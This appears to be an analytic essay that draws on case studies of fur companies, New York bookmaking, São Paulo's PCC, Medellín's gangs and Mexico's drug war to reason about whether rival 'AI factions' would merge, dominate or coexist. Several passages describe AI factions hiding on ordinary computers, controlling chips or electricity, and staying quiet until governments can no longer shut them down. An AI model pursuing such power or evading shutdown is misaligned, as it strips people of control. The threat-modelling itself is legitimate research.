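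Both companies would have gained by ending the rivalry early, but they negotiated on and off from 1804 and did not merge until March 1821. In *The North American Fur Trade* (1986), Ann Carlos and Elizabeth Hoffman draw on the companies' letters and attribute the delay to incomplete information, disputes over legal rights, changes in the environment, and each side's commitment to a strategy that made talks break down.

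Public commitments can keep two rivals fighting even when both would gain from merging. Suppose the whole trade is worth 100 a year to a merged company, while fighting leaves each rival with 20. Any split that gives both more than 20 is better for them than fighting. But if one publicly insists on 60 and the other on 55, and neither can back down without looking weak, they keep fighting and together earn 60 a year less than if they had merged.

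The companies also had reason to distrust each other's offers. In 1815 the Hudson's Bay Company was negotiating to leave the Athabasca region to its rival, but it had already sent a trading party there.

By the time they merged, much of the potential gain had gone because the rivalry had depleted the animals. Carlos and Lewis, in a history of the trade, describe a standard model in which a population of X animals grows by

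aX − bX²

each year, where a and b are constants. Growth is greatest when the population is half its natural maximum, so hunters can take the most pelts year after year at that level. At half that level again, they can take only three-quarters as many. Carlos and Lewis estimate that beaver stocks around two Hudson Bay posts had fallen about that far in the eighteenth century, when the company was competing with the French. A trader who left animals for next year risked losing them to a competitor.

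AI factions might similarly reach the bargain that suits them best only after years of damage to whatever they were fighting over, including people and infrastructure.

The merged company kept the Hudson's Bay name and charter, and Parliament extended its monopoly to the Pacific. It remained the region's only major fur buyer for about 25 years, until trappers from the south began to compete seriously in the late 1840s. A legal agreement had created the monopoly, and Parliament protected it from newcomers. The case shows that violent rivals can merge, but it is weak evidence that they could do so without a state to uphold the deal.

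### Bookmakers and loan sharks in New York

Illegal businesses can't use the courts. For decades many Americans believed that the Mafia had therefore used violence to monopolize illegal gambling and lending. The economist Peter Reuter tested this belief in *Disorganized Crime* (1983), a study of three trades in New York: bookmaking, the numbers game (an illegal lottery) and loansharking. He used police files, confiscated business records, and interviews with police, prosecutors and criminal informants.

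Reuter found no monopoly in bookmaking. The businesses were generally small, and new ones entered easily and often. Bookmakers' attempts to agree on prices failed.

Reuter's explanation is that suppressing competition costs too much. For example, a gang that could raise its profits by $300 a month by closing a small bookmaker would lose money if finding, threatening and watching the bookmaker cost $500 a month. It would also have to repeat the effort whenever somebody else started taking bets.

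A gang could avoid that expense by controlling something every bookmaker needed. Bookmakers relied on race results and scores, capital, and "layoff" betting, in which a bookmaker with too many bets on one side passes some of the risk to another bookmaker. Reuter found that the Mafia could not effectively control any of these.

Illegality also kept the businesses small. In a later essay, *Organization of Illegal Markets*, Reuter (1985) argued that illegal markets tend to contain small, short-lived firms that compete more than they collude. An important reason is that an illegal firm has no audited accounts, so outsiders won't lend it money to grow.

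This is good evidence against the idea that violence automatically produces monopoly. Police records may over-represent careless businesses, but a monopolist that controlled prices or collected payments across the city should still have left traces in the records of small operators.

Violence did restrict competition in another New York trade, the legal business of collecting rubbish from shops and offices. Reuter's *Regulating Rackets* describes how officials regulated the private companies in this trade to remove racketeers and stop violent restraints on competition, apparently without success. One likely reason for the difference from bookmaking is that a rubbish truck has to visit the same customers in public, while a bookmaker can move.

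AI factions would resemble bookmakers if a small faction could hide and survive on ordinary computers. They would be less protected if they all needed new chips, because advanced chip production has the kind of bottleneck that New York bookmaking lacked.

### São Paulo's prison gang

The Primeiro Comando da Capital (PCC), or First Capital Command, started as a prison gang in the Brazilian state of São Paulo. By some accounts it formed in response to a massacre in 1992, when police stormed a prison and 111 prisoners died. By the early 2000s it dominated the state's prisons.

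Outside São Paulo's prisons, local gangs had spent the 1990s fighting over drug sales. *Peace Dividends* (Pantaleão, 2025) dates the expansion of the Primeiro Comando da Capital (PCC), a prison gang, into the city's *favelas* (poor, largely informal settlements) mostly to 2003–2006. The PCC banned killings it hadn't authorized, reduced the open carrying of guns and held its own hearings to settle disputes.

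*Pax Monopolista and Crime* (Biderman, De Mello and colleagues, 2018) explains how a prison gang could impose such rules. A dealer can expect to go to prison sooner or later, and whoever controls the prisons can punish or protect the dealer there. Members pay a monthly fee, like an insurance premium, while they are free and stop paying if they are arrested. A challenger would have to take over prisons that the state's police guard.

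The PCC monopolized wholesale supply and protection but did not take over street dealing. It required each dealer to buy a fixed amount of drugs. A wholesaler gains when its retailers compete on price, because they sell more, but loses when they shoot each other. In Rio de Janeiro, by contrast, three large gangs each controlled both wholesale and retail trade in their own territory. A gang that captured a rival's territory gained the whole business there, and wars were frequent.

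Biderman and colleagues apply a 1971 theory by the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that organized crime mainly practises extortion. A gang can monopolize extortion most easily if its victims:

- can't protect themselves;
- can't hide;
- can't easily move away;
- have activities and earnings the gang can monitor;
- know that others are paying on the same terms.

Street dealers meet the first three conditions because their customers must be able to find them. Their sales are harder to monitor, but the fixed purchases make monitoring unnecessary and let dealers see that everyone has the same terms.

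Biderman and colleagues measured the PCC's effect on violence in 510 favelas that it entered between February 2005 and September 2009. They dated each entry from calls to an anonymous crime hotline that mentioned the gang. They tested whether police reports of crime fell after the gang arrived, compared with favelas it had not yet entered.

On average, PCC entry was associated with 0.099 fewer violent crimes per favela per month, about 11 percent of the 2005 level. The reduction came mainly from the more violent favelas, and property crime did not change. The estimated fall in homicides alone was about 16 percent, but homicides were so rare in any one favela that this estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

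The hotline is an imperfect measure. In May 2006 the PCC launched coordinated attacks on the police, and within two months the share of these favelas with reported PCC activity rose from 46 to 74 percent. Some callers may have started using the gang's name because they had heard it on the news. Residents might also have stopped reporting crimes to the police once the gang handled disputes, but surveys suggest that victims in favelas became more likely to report assaults.

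Other researchers doubt that the PCC reduced homicide at all. *O “Mistério de São Paulo” e o Papel do PCC* (Justus, Kahn and Cerqueira, 2016) found no statistical evidence that the gang explained the fall in São Paulo state's homicide rate. The paper measured the gang's importance in each place by the number of attacks there in May 2006. Pantaleão objects that the PCC chose its targets strategically, so the attacks don't show where it was strongest.

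The comparison between favelas is the better test, but it supports only a modest effect. São Paulo's homicide rate fell from nearly 50 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 10 in 2013, and the fall began before the PCC spread through the favelas. An 11 percent reduction in violent crime can explain only a small part of that decline.

Pantaleão also finds that areas the PCC entered had, on average, about 15.5 percent more formal jobs and 23.7 percent more registered businesses than they otherwise would have had. Pantaleão thinks this is partly because the PCC earns its money from drugs and doesn't systematically extort residents or shops.

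The peace depended on the state's cooperation. The 2006 attacks reportedly began because the authorities were moving PCC leaders to a maximum-security prison, and more than 150 people died in the attacks and the police reprisals. The PCC and the state then largely left each other alone until 2012. In September 2025, gunmen killed São Paulo's former police chief, and it is highly likely that the PCC was responsible, according to Global Initiative's *The PCC’s mafia moment*.

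Counting drug sellers would not reveal the PCC's power, because many dealers remained independent. Similarly, a dominant AI faction might leave dozens of others running if it controlled something they all needed. The outcome would look multipolar but be unipolar in practice. The dominant faction might also keep the peace among the others for its own benefit, but that would not guarantee that it treated them or humans well.

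### Medellín's two layers

No single gang dominates Medellín, Colombia's second-largest city, and its gangs are not constantly at war. *Gang rule* (Blattman, Duncan and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 350 small gangs, called *combos*, occupy nearly all of the city's low- and middle-income neighbourhoods. Above them are larger, mafia-like organizations called *razones*, which have combos of their own. The researchers interviewed 140 members of 79 groups, including 13 razones, and surveyed nearly 7,000 residents and businesses.

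Like a government, most combos punish theft, settle quarrels between neighbours and collect a tax in return. In about a third of these neighbourhoods, residents said the combo, not the state, was the main provider of security and dispute resolution.

Blattman and colleagues used a 1987 redrawing of Medellín's districts to test whether gangs retreat when the state becomes stronger. The new borders left some blocks further from their police and municipal offices than similar blocks just across the border. Over the following decades the city nearly tripled its police officers per person. By 2019, residents of blocks that were 400 metres closer to the state's offices reported 23 percent more gang rule.

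Gang leaders explained that selling drugs is profitable and disorder attracts the police, so a gang near a police station has more reason to keep its streets quiet. The extra gang rule did appear mainly in neighbourhoods with the most valuable drug trade. Leaders also thought that gang rule would make residents more loyal, but the survey found no evidence of that.

Wanting to keep the police away probably also discourages gangs from expanding by force, because a war would bring the police in. If so, hundreds of combos survive partly because the state, though it has failed to remove them, deters them from attacking each other. AI factions might similarly avoid open conflict while human governments could still shut down whichever faction caused the most trouble, but that restraint would weaken as governments lost that ability.

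In Medellín, the number of rivals also depends on the area counted. The city has hundreds of combos, but a resident of one block typically deals with one combo and the state. Similarly, a person or small company might be under the power of one local AI faction, even if there were hundreds worldwide.

### Mexico's crackdowns

In December 2006 Mexico had six major drug trafficking organizations. The federal government, led by the National Action Party (PAN), then began a large campaign against them, and more than 60,000 people died in drug-related violence over the next several years. But violence and police action often rise together, and it isn't obvious which causes which.

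Dell's *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* (2015) addressed this by studying close mayoral elections from 2007 to 2010. PAN mayors tended to support the crackdown. Towns where the PAN candidate barely won should otherwise resemble those where the candidate barely lost, and Dell found that the two groups did have similar characteristics and levels of past violence.

After the elections, towns with a new PAN mayor had 27 to 33 more drug-related homicides per 100,000 people per year than towns where the party narrowly lost. Drug-related violence rose to 5.5 times its earlier level where PAN won, but only doubled where it lost. The difference lasted throughout the mayor's term.

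Dell concludes that the crackdowns weakened whichever traffickers controlled a town, and rivals then tried to take it from them. Several findings support this:

- Traffickers killing each other accounted for over 85 percent of drug-related violence.
- The increases were concentrated in the towns that were probably most valuable to traffickers.
- According to Biderman and colleagues' summary of the study, violence rose only where a rival organization controlled trafficking in a neighbouring town.

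A crackdown can raise a rival organization's chance of taking a town while lowering the town's value. Suppose a town is worth 100 to the rival, an attack costs 40, and the rival has a 30 percent chance of winning. The expected gain before costs is 30, which is less than 40, so the rival stays away. If a crackdown raises the chance of winning to 60 percent but reduces the town's value to 80, the expected gain is 48 and the rival attacks. Dell notes that traffickers may also have underestimated how long the resulting wars would last.

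The crackdowns also pushed trafficking elsewhere. Dell modelled the cheapest road routes to the US border and recalculated them as close PAN victories made some towns harder to cross. When a new predicted route ran through a town, the value of drugs seized there rose by about 18 percent. The chance of at least one drug-related homicide in a given month rose from 4.8 to 6.2 percent.

Government action caused some of the violence, but the economist Fernanda Sobrino attributes part of it to cartels competing for the heroin market. In a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Mexican drug war and its intensification* (2019), she found that more cartels moved into areas suited to growing opium poppies after 2010. Homicides rose further as a second, third, fourth and fifth cartel became active in the same place.

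Dell's study provides the strongest causal evidence among these cases and is directly relevant to attempts to restrain a leading AI faction. If humans shut down half of the leader's data centres but could not protect the rest, another faction might attack it. Weakening the leader would then start a war instead of preserving a balance. A safer policy would weaken the main rivals together, or at least ensure that none could quickly exploit another's losses.

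### What the cases have in common

One organization came to dominate in two of the five trades, and in both it controlled something its rivals needed or had an advantage they could not match. The PCC controlled prisons and wholesale supply. The Hudson's Bay Company could ship furs to Europe and return with new goods within a year, while the North West Company's overland route through Montreal took about three times as long. New York's bookmakers did not depend on any comparable bottleneck. This suggests that whether several AI factions survive depends less on whether they can attack each other than on whether one can control the others' supply of chips or electricity.

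States influenced every case, sometimes limiting consolidation and sometimes helping it. They could punish the largest or most violent criminal organization, which gave such groups a reason to stay small or quiet. But Parliament protected the fur monopoly, and Brazil's prisons gave the PCC its base. AI factions with no state above them would have neither the threat of punishment nor the help. The missing threat probably matters more, because a faction with its own weapons could guard a bottleneck without a state's help, but nobody would be left to punish it for becoming too powerful.

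These cases can't show how often violent competition ends in monopoly, because researchers chose them partly for the company archives, police files or willing interviewees they left behind. Biderman and colleagues point out that interviews with drug dealers miss those who are dead or in jail. The same bias affects which contests get studied. If one gang had quickly killed all its rivals, there might be few records and no losers left to interview.
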